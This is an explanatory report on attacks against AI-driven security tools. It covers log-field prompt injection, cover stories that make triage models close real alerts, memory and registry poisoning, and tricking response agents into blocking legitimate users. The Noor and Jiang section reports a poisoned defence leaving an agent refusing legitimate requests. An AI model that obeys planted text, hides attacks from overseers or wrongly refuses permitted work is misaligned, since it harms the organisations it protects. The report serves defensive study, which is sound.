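# Attacks on AI-driven security tools and the risks of security agents that can change systems

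## What AI-driven security tools do and how much they may change

Most large organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor their computers for attacks and respond to them. Laptops, servers, mail systems and firewalls record their activity, detection software flags suspicious records, and analysts work out which of those point to a real attack. Since about 2023, security vendors have been adding large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to this work. At first the models summarised and explained. Later they began to investigate, and in some products they can now help to block an address, cut a machine off from the network or suspend an account.

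Attackers write much of what these tools read, because the tools examine evidence such as phishing emails and malicious commands. An attacker can therefore try to manipulate the tool as well as hide from it. The resulting harm depends heavily on what the tool has permission to change, which varies between products and even between installations of the same product.

### The path of an alert

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment. The document starts a command-line program, which fetches a file from an address nobody in the organisation has contacted before.

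The laptop runs endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which records which programs start, what started them, the commands used and where the programs connect. EDR can usually also stop a program or isolate the machine from the network. It sends its records to a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store that also collects logs from firewalls, mail servers and sign-in services and lets analysts search them together. The record of this one command is among perhaps millions that arrive that day.

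A detection rule matches the records, since legitimate documents rarely start a command-line program, and the match produces an alert. The team then does alert triage, which means deciding which alerts are real attacks, which ones it can close and which need a person. An analyst doing triage by hand would check whether anyone has seen the downloaded file before, what the program did next, and whether the employee's account has signed in from an unusual location. If these checks suggest an attack, the team moves to containment, which means limiting the attack by, for example, isolating the laptop, blocking the address or suspending the account.

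Security tools have mostly used language models for triage. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one such product, the Triage and Investigation Agent in Google Security Operations. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert because related events may still be arriving. It then reads the alert and its metadata, and stops if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it looks up file fingerprints, addresses and domains in Google's threat intelligence, checks when they first and last appeared in the organisation's own systems, and reconstructs which program started which. It uses these findings to plan and run further searches. The analyst gets a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level, a written explanation and suggested next steps. Google Cloud says an investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

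At the end of all this the laptop is still on the network. Isolating it takes a person or another piece of software.

### Kinds of tool

The term "AI-driven" covers quite different kinds of software. The oldest kind is the learned detector, a statistical model that vendors train on past examples to score each email, file or sign-in. Spam filters have worked this way for decades. An attacker can fool a detector into giving a wrong score, but cannot command most detectors, because they do not follow written instructions.

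Summarising assistants take in text and return text, such as a plain-language explanation of an obscure command or a draft incident report, and an analyst decides what to do with it. An investigating agent, like Google's, also chooses its own next step. It runs a search, reads the results and uses them to decide what to search for next.

Code-review agents examine proposed changes to a program before the software goes into use. They comment on flaws, and some also write the fixes. Where these agents run matters to security teams because the automated systems that build software often hold the keys for publishing it.

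Other agents respond to alerts. Automated response is older than language models, and SOCs have for years used playbooks, which are scripts that carry out fixed steps when a certain type of alert arrives. This is called security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). Newer products combine playbooks with a model. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes a preview feature in which agents gather evidence and reason about an alert, while deterministic playbooks supply the fixed steps.

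### How a model comes to change anything

A language model only produces text, so it needs tool calls to do anything else. The developer gives the model a list of functions (search the logs, look up an address, isolate a machine), and the model writes a structured request that names one function and gives its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes another request or stops. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard single-agent design as this kind of loop, with planning before the action and a memory to carry results forward.

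The surrounding software needs permission for whatever it runs. It gets that permission from a service credential, which is a key, token or account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The credential sets the outer limit on what the agent can do, whatever its written instructions are. If an operator tells an agent never to suspend accounts but gives it a credential that can suspend them, the agent can still do so. A read-only tool can retrieve and interpret data but cannot change any system. A write-capable agent can change settings, accounts, code or machines through its tools, with or without human approval.

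Two examples from Microsoft's documentation show how much the permissions of security tools can vary. The setup guide for Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent recommends creating a new identity for the agent, with only the permissions that triage requires. The customer can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. Defender for Identity, Microsoft's identity protection software, uses a far stronger credential. According to Microsoft, its sensor by default acts as the LocalSystem account of the domain controller. The domain controller is the server that checks who may log in to a Windows network, and LocalSystem is the operating system's own, nearly unrestricted account on that server.

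The result of a tool call is also text, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants text in data an AI system will read, to try to make the system serve the attacker instead of its operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* attributes the weakness to agents' inability to tell a real instruction from a malicious one hidden in the data. In the attack it covers, a company's own security controls deliver the malicious instruction.

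People use "prompt injection" loosely, so the word "indirect" matters. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) applies the term to spies who used Anthropic's Claude themselves and persuaded it that they were doing legitimate security testing. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not use the tool and only needs to get a line of text into something it will read.

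Long before language models, security engineers knew the underlying problem as the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. In Norm Hardy's classic example from 1988, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user with no right to change those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

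Tighter passwords would not have helped in Hardy's story, because nobody broke the access controls. A hijacked security agent, like the compiler, misuses access it was properly given. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Help Net Security, 2026) makes the same point, that an agent with entirely appropriate access could still meet a malicious instruction in an outside document and try to carry it out. The agent is also easier to reach. Hardy's user needed an account on the machine, but almost anyone can send an email or make a request that a firewall will log.

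### Four levels of authority

Security tools can usefully be sorted by what they are allowed to do to a system, separately from how sophisticated they are. The earlier example of the suspect laptop illustrates each level of permission below.

| Level | What the tool may do | What happens with the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Read and report | Retrieve data and give a verdict | The tool reports that the command was probably an attack |
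| Recommend | Propose a specific change, which a person makes by other means | The tool proposes isolation, and an analyst isolates the laptop from the EDR console |
| Act after approval | Prepare a change and make it once a person agrees | The tool isolates the laptop when an analyst clicks "approve" |
| Act alone | Make the change without asking | The tool isolates the laptop and notifies the team |

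The largest technical difference is between tools that only recommend changes and tools that make them after a person approves. A tool that only recommends needs no write permission, while one that acts on a click must be able to change the firewall or the account system. That click is then one of the few things that can stop a bad proposal from being carried out.

A security tool's authority to change systems is different from its autonomy, in the sense of independent planning. Lazer and colleagues give a five-step scale of autonomy, from static inference, where a system answers a single request, up to "fully agentic" systems that plan, act and learn continuously. They rate the security risk as rising with each step, because behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit. That seems right, but a tool with more autonomy does not always have more authority. Google's triage agent revises its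 plan as evidence comes in, but its documented output is a verdict with some suggestions. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security suite, follows a set sequence from correlated signals to a response, yet it suspends accounts without anyone's approval. Authority is the more useful measure for judging what a wrong decision would break.

Resolving alerts does not fit neatly into the table. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent holds mostly read permissions plus one called "Alerts (manage)". According to Microsoft, the agent marks alerts it judges to be false alarms as false positives and resolves them, and it leaves alerts it judges real open for an analyst. This changes no machine or account, but the agent is hard to call "read-only" because it changes the analysts' work queue on its own. If it resolves the alert for a real attack by mistake, no one may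 look at that attack.

### What current products may change without approval

The capabilities here are vendors' claims about their own products, and some of the pages are plainly sales material.

Microsoft's attack disruption has the broadest documented authority to act alone. In its overview of the feature, Microsoft lists the responses it takes automatically during an attack:

- blocking a suspicious device's communication with other machines
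- blocking the addresses of devices that the customer has not enrolled
- suspending user accounts
- stopping a compromised identity from reaching protected devices, without suspending the account itself

Full isolation of a laptop and actions on Okta and Amazon cloud accounts are in preview. The customer's security team can undo any of these actions and can exempt users, devices and addresses, though Microsoft advises against exemptions.

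The decision to act comes from a mixture of models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, so the system is closer to a learned detector that can act on its detections than to a chatbot with tools. Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for containment actions, and defines confidence as the precision of its detectors on real production data. If that figure is accurate, up to one action in a hundred could still be mistaken. The figure also describes ordinary operation, so it is little guide to how the detectors would perform against someone trying to get an uncompromised machine contained.

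What the attack disruption feature can do automatically depends on a setting for each device group. "Full" remediation is the recommended setting, and "no automated response" excludes a group from automated containment. Microsoft states that the "Semi" level lets attack disruption start without manual approval, although an administrator might expect the name to mean that a person approves the action first.

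CrowdStrike, another large vendor, has the opposite default. The FAQ on *Charlotte AI*, the product page for its AI analyst, states that Charlotte takes no automated response actions by default and that the ready-made agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations. Customers can then configure actions to run alone or to wait for approval. *Charlotte Agentic SOAR*, the page for the companion automation product, offers a choice for every workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution. CrowdStrike's 2025 post had advertised automatic isolation of machines and termination of malicious processes, which is consistent with the default if the customer has switched those actions on. Knowing that an organization uses Charlotte therefore tells an outsider almost nothing about what the software can change there.

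In February, Cisco (2026) announced firewall features for its AgenticOps line. The software analyses traffic and proposes tighter access controls or fixes for performance problems, which a person can execute "with a single click". Cisco aimed to make these features generally available in May 2026 and warned that many products in the announcement were still in development. The same announcement describes networking software that acts without a click, "autonomously tuning" radio settings, traffic priorities and routes. According to OODA Loop's short news brief, *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, the autonomous SOC agents now shipping can rewrite firewall rules. The brief is right that write access to firewalls is arriving, but Cisco's announcement does not show that its agents rewrite the rules without a person's approval.

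Vendors defend autonomy mainly on grounds of speed, and their newest products make it less clear when a tool will ask for approval and when it will act alone. Ramsey and Chakravarty promise that analysts keep "absolute control" of critical, high-impact actions in Google's combination of agents and playbooks. TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google had not given detailed criteria for when a containment step needs a human. Microsoft made a similar promise in November 2026 for Perception, its new platform of security agents. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets the customer's conditions, but that security teams must approve high-impact actions and decide which actions need approval. So isolating a laptop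 might count as high-impact at a hospital but routine at a software company.

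## Why hostile data can steer these tools, and what write access adds

Any AI assistant that opens emails or web pages may read text that an attacker wrote. Security tools are a special case because defenders collect such text to record what attackers do.

### Evidence written by the attacker

Someone attacking a public website chooses the address they request, the username they try, the text they submit and the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to identify itself. The server logs all of this because an investigator may need it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter the logs afterwards, and who knows only that a language model will read them later. This attacker can still get text in front of the model by including it in the request that carries the attack, because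 the server logs the request. They don't have to hope that the right person opens it, as they would if they planted the text in a document.

Cloud services have the same problem. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that providers correctly record file names and user-agent strings word for word, even when an attacker made them up. The researchers built an AI agent to investigate visits to a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. A decoy therefore produces unusually few false alarms, but it also makes injection easier, because an attacker who can write to it can be fairly sure that the defender's agent will read the result. They specify a defence against this but say their prototype does not include it.

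Attackers control only part of what a log contains. The cloud provider records which credential made a request and which address it came from, and Manivannan and Alharthi use only such provider-written fields to decide which events belong together. Defenders still need the other fields, because the command an attacker typed is often the best evidence of what the attacker did.

Telling the model that the log is data and not instructions helps against planted orders but does much less against planted lies. Suppose a recorded command includes a claim that it belongs to an approved repair. Real repairs leave notes like that, so a triage tool has to give the claim some weight or it would raise the alarm over a lot of legitimate work. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran language models on alerts from a simulated company network and found that the text that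 fooled them consisted of cover stories of this kind, while outright orders rarely worked.

### Other routes in

Log text is the route that anybody on the internet can use. The other routes mostly demand more access or more patience.

One way to attack an agent is through its tools. A model picks a tool by reading its description, which someone outside the organisation may have written. Many agents reach their tools through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. A malicious entry in the list of available tools can offer a function that does not exist or point the agent to a server the attacker runs. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, calls this registry poisoning. Legitimate connectors carry risks too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani,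 Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that MCP connectors frequently run with broad access to the machine that hosts them.

Some agents also keep notes from one case to the next. A false note that a certain address belongs to the company's testing contractor could distort investigations long after the log line that led to it is gone. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes an earlier attack of this type, AgentPoison, which inserts malicious examples into an agent's long-term memory so that a trigger later makes the agent retrieve them.

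*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to AI agents, adds attacks through the software supply chain. Attackers can distribute malicious plugins, tools and whole agents through channels that the customer trusts, or tamper with installers and updates. The taxonomy also covers theft of the tokens that let an agent use other services. An attacker with an agent's token can send commands directly to the firewall with the agent's authority, even if the model resists every planted instruction.

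Poisoned training data is probably the slowest route. Security teams train and tune their detectors on past activity, so accuracy depends on how that activity was labeled. If an attacker gets an intrusion marked as harmless and that label enters the next training set, the next model is trained on the error. Something similar can happen without a language model. Canale's tuned detection rules learn during a 12-hour warm-up which alerts ordinary activity sets off, and then suppress those alerts. A simulator can guarantee that this activity is innocent, but a company that tunes its rules on live traffic cannot be sure that no intruder was already at work.

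### One planted field, two tools

In the earlier laptop example, a malicious document started a command-line program. The attacker wrote the command, so they can add a comment that the program ignores, such as a fake note from the IT department.

1. The EDR software on the laptop records the whole command, including the remark, and sends it to the SIEM.
2. A detection rule fires, and the resulting alert contains the command.
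3. The AI tool fetches the alert. The software around the model joins the operator's instructions, the alert and the recorded command into one text and passes it to the model.
4. The model writes a reply. If the remark has worked, the reply reflects it.

So far, the attack works the same way whether or not the tool can change anything. A read-only assistant replies with a verdict or a summary. The remark presents the command as routine maintenance, and the assistant labels it harmless or leaves it out of the summary, which is known as suppression. Nothing on the network has changed, but the attacker is still on the laptop and nobody has a reason to investigate. Pandey and Bhujang study only this kind of harm. They argue that a bad label or summary can delay containment even when the model has no tools.

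The remark could also mislead the analyst about an attack that the assistant does report. Manivannan and Alharthi worry about fabricated indicators, such as addresses unrelated to the intrusion, which the analyst would be inclined to trust because the tool's other findings were sound. The analyst might then spend hours investigating the wrong machine. If the assistant can send anything externally, an attacker can also use the remark to request data from other logs.

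If the agent has write access, an attacker can use the remark to request an action. The model writes a tool call, for example to let the attacker's download address through the firewall. The surrounding software confirms that the agent's credential covers firewall changes and changes the rule. With other permissions, the same sequence could add the attacker's account to an administrators' group, switch off the EDR sensor on the laptop or isolate healthy machines.

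Suppression makes the organisation miss something it would have detected. A hijacked change can give the attacker something new, such as an open port or an account, and the change looks legitimate. The firewall's records, for example, show the security agent editing a rule, which is its job. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park argues that conventional monitoring finds nothing unusual when every step of an attack uses the agent's own credentials and approved tools. That is slightly too strong, since a monitor could still flag an agent that changed a rule for the whole company while investigating one laptop. But a monitor that looks for stolen passwords or malicious programs would find neither.

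### Where the line between reading and writing breaks down

Write access clearly matters. Even so, the label "read-only" is a poor guide to how much harm a tool can do.

People or other software usually act on what the tool reports. If a playbook isolates every machine the assistant rates as compromised and closes every alert it rates as harmless, an attacker who controls the assistant's verdicts controls the playbook, even though the assistant has no write permission. A tired analyst who accepts every recommendation gives the attacker much the same control. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* lists floods of alerts and approval requests as a way to wear down human oversight. The tool therefore effectively has the authority of any person or software that follows its output without checking it.

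A tool that only reads can still leak data if it has a way to send data out. Investigation tools often do, because they look up suspicious addresses and files with outside services. If an attacker can influence what goes into a lookup, the lookup can carry data out with it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which concerns agents that test potentially hostile systems, treats disclosing findings to an attacker as a separate violation from acting outside the permitted scope. Surapani and colleagues likewise hold that both reads and writes need authorisation.

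Park describes a support agent that posts authentication tokens from a company's database in a public comment thread. The agent has limited write access (it can post comments), and the damage comes from combining that access with access to secrets.

The restriction may also fail technically. Park's team found that a database connector advertised as read-only still had a flaw that let requests bypass the restriction. The flaw had been public for more than a year, and users had downloaded the connector over 100,000 times. The connector disappeared from Docker Hub, a public software library, shortly after the team reported the problem in January 2026.

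A read-only tool can be more dangerous than one that can change systems. Suppose, hypothetically, that one tool can only isolate company laptops, one at a time and for at most thirty minutes. If an attacker hijacks it, an employee loses up to half an hour of work. A second tool is read-only, but it can search all the company's mailboxes and logs and query outside websites. An attacker who hijacks this tool could use it to send passwords and customer records out of the company. The company can change the passwords, but it cannot get the records back.

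A tool's blast radius is the set of systems and data that one wrong or hijacked action can affect. Because this includes data, even a read-only tool has a blast radius. A tool with narrow, reversible write permissions can have a smaller one than a tool with broad read permissions.

### Turning the defence against its owner

An attacker can do damage without giving the model any instructions. If a defence blocks whatever appears to be attacking, the attacker can fake an attack that appears to come from a legitimate user, and the defence will cut that user off. This induced self-harm needs separate treatment because a model that never obeys planted text could still act on false evidence while following its real instructions.

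The problem is much older than language models. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, examined intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack. Some of these systems could also respond automatically. Many attacks of the time used protocols in which the sender does not need to see a reply, so attackers could forge the return address. If a system blocked the apparent sender, the attacker could choose who lost access. Ptacek and Newsham gave the example of the network's DNS servers, which translate names into numerical addresses and without which most other services soon stop working.

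They also observed that stronger responses did more damage when attackers abused them. A system that only cut individual connections could disrupt those connections but usually not the whole network, while one that rewrote a router's filters could cut off entire sites. Routers could also hold only a limited number of filters, so an attacker could fake enough attacks to fill that space, leaving no room for a response to a real one.

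They advised that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic response, because anyone can forge them without seeing the target's replies. Vendors seem to have followed this advice. On the Firewall Wizards mailing list in February 2000, Patrick Kopf noted that BlackICE Defender, an early security product, blocked traffic only for attacks whose source an attacker could not forge. Robert Graham, the chief technology officer of the company behind it, replied that even genuine scans were too common to justify changing the firewall for each one. The product reacted strongly when the customer's own machine answered a request meant for Back Orifice, a program that gave intruders remote control. This is a sensible trigger, since an outsider can forge a request much more easily than the victim's reply.

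*Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* (Cid, 2007) showed that planted log text can produce the same result. These three programs read login records and blocked addresses that had failed too often. Cid's longer article, *Log injection* (2007), traces the flaw to the programs' search patterns, which matched text supplied by a stranger as if the login service had written it. The stranger could therefore get any address they chose blocked. DenyHosts would even block every address at once, including those the administrator had told it never to block. Adding one character to the DenyHosts pattern fixed the flaw there by tying the pattern to the end of the line. A language model has no search pattern to tighten, which is a large part of why the newer problem is harder to fix.

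Defences that write their own rules are vulnerable to a slower version of this attack. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) studied systems that automatically produced filters against new worms (programs that spread by themselves). An attacker could manipulate such a system until its filters denied service to the network it was supposed to protect.

Noor and Jiang produced a similar effect with language models. They tested Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which checks whether an AI agent's past actions were harmful and, if so, writes a rule to prevent a repeat. In a simulated workplace chat system, they planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent complied, and SED correctly flagged this as harmful, but it wrote a rule so broad that the agent began to refuse legitimate requests to add or invite people. The agent completed all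 50 such requests (five tasks in each of ten runs) with a clean memory, but 18 after one planted episode.

The success rate was 52% in a second batch of ten runs, compared with 36% in the first, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But in every poisoned run in both batches, the agent refused something it should have done. SED still blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts, and unrelated tasks still succeeded, so a team that only checked whether its defence stopped attacks would have missed the problem. A serious limitation of the attack is that the agent must first obey the planted instruction. Three other models, including Kimi K3, resisted it in the settings Noor and Jiang tried, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from.

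A response agent that compares several sources should be harder to fool with a faked attack than a tool that trusts a single packet, but comparing sources helps only up to a point. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that reconstructs intrusions from logs. When the experimenters injected forged network records amounting to 5% of the day's total for a machine, the system's precision (the share of its findings that were correct) fell by 8.7 percentage points to 81.7%. Checks against other kinds of records reduced the effect of the forgeries. An attacker could also try to reproduce mistakes that such systems already make on their own. In Canale's simulation, 2 of the 16 automatic containment actions a day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack, with nobody trying to cause the error. An agent that can suspend accounts also gives an attacker more precise targets than a DNS server,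 such as the analyst on call that night.

### From one attempt to expected harm

A rough formula helps to compare these risks:

expected harm = attempts × chance that the tool reads the text × chance that it follows the text × chance that the system permits the action × harm before reversal

Each chance assumes that the previous step has succeeded. For a faked attack, "follows the text" becomes "accepts the false evidence".

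An attacker can try again with almost no effort by sending another web request, but each attempt that raises an alert gives a person a chance to notice the attack.

The chance that the tool reads the text depends largely on whether the text is attached to an alert. In Canale's simulation, about 422,500 events a day produced only 85 alerts for the language model, each with at most 25 events attached, so the model saw no more than about 0.5% of the day's events. A remark in a random log line would almost certainly go unread. But an attacker who wants to suppress an alert has already set one off, and an attacker who wants the model to read something can set off a decoy alert on purpose, which brings the chance of being read close to one.

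How often a model follows hostile text in the data it reads depends on the model, the task and the wording, and measured rates range from zero to nearly every attempt. Whether the agent is permitted to take the resulting action depends on its credential and on any policy gate. A policy gate is ordinary code outside the model that uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or escalate each proposed action.

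The harm from a mistaken change depends on how quickly someone reverses it and what happens in the meantime. Reconnecting an isolated laptop after ten minutes ends most of the harm, but closing a firewall port that an agent opened may not if an attacker has already used it to install something that no longer needs the port.

Suppose a tool reads half of the planted lines and follows a fifth of those it reads, and its credential always permits the action. Each attempt then succeeds 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 10% of the time. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker has about a 65% chance of at least one success. After 22 attempts, that chance exceeds 90%.

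The expected number of successes in ten attempts is one. The formula should use this figure when each success adds harm, for example by leaking another batch of records. The 65% chance of at least one success is more useful when a single success is enough, as with an open route into the network.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because they all face the same model with the same instructions. In an extreme case, a 10% average could mean that the tool always fails on one type of alert in ten and never on the others. Ten attempts on the same type of alert would then do no better than one. On the other hand, an adaptive attacker, who sees some result of each attempt and revises the next one, could do better than an attacker who repeatedly guesses blindly.

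Canale's attackers did adapt, but they still succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. Against the weaker model, they succeeded in 22% of cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight, compared with about 86% if attempts were independent. Against the stronger model, they succeeded in 17% at the first attempt and gained nothing from three more, compared with a predicted 53% or so. Assuming independence would have overestimated the risk from repeated attempts in both tests, but using only the single-attempt rate would have badly underestimated it for the weaker model.

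The calculation does not apply to policy gates either, because fixed rules produce the same result every time. A gate that blocks an agent from accessing the firewall will block the hundredth request as well as the first. But it offers no protection against an attacker who can use an action the rules permit.

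## Experiments on tools that read and judge

### Learned malware detectors

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to get almost any malicious program past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The product scored every Windows program from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers extracted the scoring code, ran it on their own files and looked for what changed the score. The software reduced each file to 7,000 numbers, many of which depended only on the text inside the file. It also held a short list of approved program families, one of which was a popular online game.

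The researchers guessed that Cylance had trained the network to accept the game, and that the network now associated the game's text with harmless software. When they added this text to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, its score rose from −852 to +999. The trick worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, puts the bypass's reported success rate at about 85% and Cylance's own figure at 50%, and notes that attackers would need little effort either way. Within three days, Cylance issued a patch that removed the most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center still expected attackers to be able to exploit the remaining features, because other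 neural networks have the same weakness. It advised vendors to keep older methods, such as signatures and rules, alongside machine learning.

Cylance's network had learned a shortcut. Even when nobody is attacking, shortcuts can make a detector that does well on evasion tests fail badly on ordinary new software. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and found that known evasion tricks barely worked. Padding a malicious file with harmless content succeeded at most 1% of the time, and padding calculated with full knowledge of the network succeeded at most 16.8% of the time. But MalConv had learned to recognise the tools that developers use to build software. The share of harmless programs it flagged rose from 0.09% to 29.9% when the programs were built with tools absent from its training data.

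Skylight Cyber had to reverse-engineer Cylance's product to find text that would fool it, but an attacker can start trying sentences on a language model without doing that first.

### Planted text in labels, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds of planted text:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- false authority, such as a note that claims to come from a SOC administrator
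- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by an official conclusion
- a disguised order, formatted to look like encoded data

They tested each kind on three tasks, asking OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to label a log, summarise it or recommend a response. Every test used 200 synthetic logs, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or commands inserted into a web form. The researchers added the text to one attacker-written field in each malicious log. They counted a success when the model labelled the attack harmless, left it out of the summary or played it down, or advised against any action.

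Direct orders never changed a label, and disguised orders failed on all three jobs. These failures also serve as a rough control. The model labelled none of the 120 attacks harmless when they contained an order, so it could evidently recognise the attacks. Its mistakes with other planted text therefore probably came from that text.

False authority was the best way to change a label, and it suppressed 82 of 120 attacks (68%) when no defence was in place. Forged structure was the best way to corrupt a summary and succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers found that almost none of those summaries carried an explicit "benign" label. They left the attack out or softened it, so a monitor that searched for the label would have missed nearly all the corrupted summaries.

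Pandey and Bhujang then tested three defences against an undefended prompt. "Tagged fields" wraps each log field in labelled tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. "Keyword filter" adds software that removes suspicious phrases before the model sees them. "Fixed answers" uses the tags without the filter and restricts the output to one of a few set labels or sentences. The table gives success rates for the two kinds of text that worked.

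| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: forged structure | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: forged structure | Advice: false authority | Advice: forged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Tagged fields | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Fixed answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

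Averaged over all four kinds of text and all three jobs, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tagged fields, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. Two of the four kinds, direct and disguised orders, hardly worked even with no defence. Against the other two, false authority and forged structure, the keyword filter and fixed answers did about equally well, cutting the average from about 50% to 23% and 24% respectively. An attacker would also pick whichever text works best, which for labels succeeded 22% of the time against the filter and 33% against fixed answers.

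Fixed answers helped unevenly because they restrict the output only after the model has read the planted text. Attacks on summaries succeeded less often, since fixed answers can keep the model from writing a reassuring story, but the model can still pick the reassuring option.

False authority changed 15% of labels with tagged fields alone but 33% once Pandey and Bhujang added fixed answers, and the cause of the increase is unclear. Each figure is uncertain by up to about 9 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the claim of authority reaches the model intact without a keyword filter, but that was also true with tagged fields alone. They also suggest that a forced choice between two labels tips the model towards "benign", although their method lists three labels, including "suspicious".

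The biggest limitation is the model, gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI launched in 2024 and which was several generations old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The paper itself shows how quickly such results date. A simple simulator that the researchers built from earlier published findings predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of attacks in undefended classification, but in the actual tests they suppressed none. The 68% figure could be similarly wrong for a product sold today.

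Other experiments give very different rates. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called LogInject with 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. They tried to make three commercial models conceal activity, raise false alarms, leak information or produce output of the attacker's choosing. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter examining one entry at a time would miss it, still worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks cut success by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked.

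Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 362 successes in 2,250 runs (16.1%) against a log summariser, using five open models and nine test conditions. Averages like this depend on which goals, models and defences the experimenters included, so they do not give a typical success rate. The LogInject result shows that not all newer work has found planted text harmless.

Most of this work also doesn't send the attack text through a real logging system, which may cut off a long field or rewrite its contents before any model reads it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, addresses this by listing the attacker-written fields that survive in a production SIEM and testing whether text in each one reaches and steers the agents that use it.

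### Attacks that models close by mistake

A model can wrongly dismiss an alert even when the attacker has planted nothing to mislead it. Canale measured such mistakes in a simulated company with 200 people and 35 kinds of log. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and one of two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or the stronger Gemini 4, decided which alerts to close. The model received the alert, the latest events behind it and some context, such as a person's role and usual working hours. If it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert was closed.

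One simulated run contained 73 attacks, and the detection software caught 39 of them. Flash-lite reduced false alarms from 32.7 a day to 2.7, and Gemini 4 reduced them to 3.3, a drop of about 90% in both cases. But flash-lite also removed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%).

In this run, Canale had planted crude instructions in a tenth of the fields that attackers could write. Such instructions had almost no effect in a separate test, so nearly all of these losses were probably ordinary errors. The models had the right records but misjudged them. Every event they cited was real, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack.

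Letting Gemini 4 investigate with search tools reduced the number of erased attacks from 12 to 9 but raised false alarms to 9.3 a day. Removing the context about people and devices lowered the share of all attacks that flash-lite kept from 30% to 21% and did not change its false alarms.

### Orders and cover stories

Canale ran the same simulated events with and without planted instructions to isolate their effect. The planted strings included fake tool calls and orders to classify the event as harmless or ignore earlier instructions. Even when the strings filled every field the attacker could write, flash-lite closed only one case because of them, and it left open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of them and rated cases containing them as malicious. Instructions addressed to the reader are unusual in a log, so a model can easily treat them as evidence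 against whoever wrote them.

An adaptive attacker did better. Another model proposed text for a field the attacker controlled, received only the verdict and tried again. Canale allowed it eight tries against flash-lite and, to limit costs, four against Gemini 4. The table separates the cases each model closed by itself from those it closed after the attack. The counts of additional cases were calculated from the published percentages.

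| | flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Additional cases closed after one try | 6 | 4 |
| Additional cases closed within four tries | 10 | 4 |
| Additional cases closed within eight tries | 15 | Not tested |

The attacker's success rates of 56% and 17% therefore apply only to the 27 and 24 cases, respectively, that the models had not already closed without an attack. More than half of flash-lite's 34 losses occurred without an attacker.

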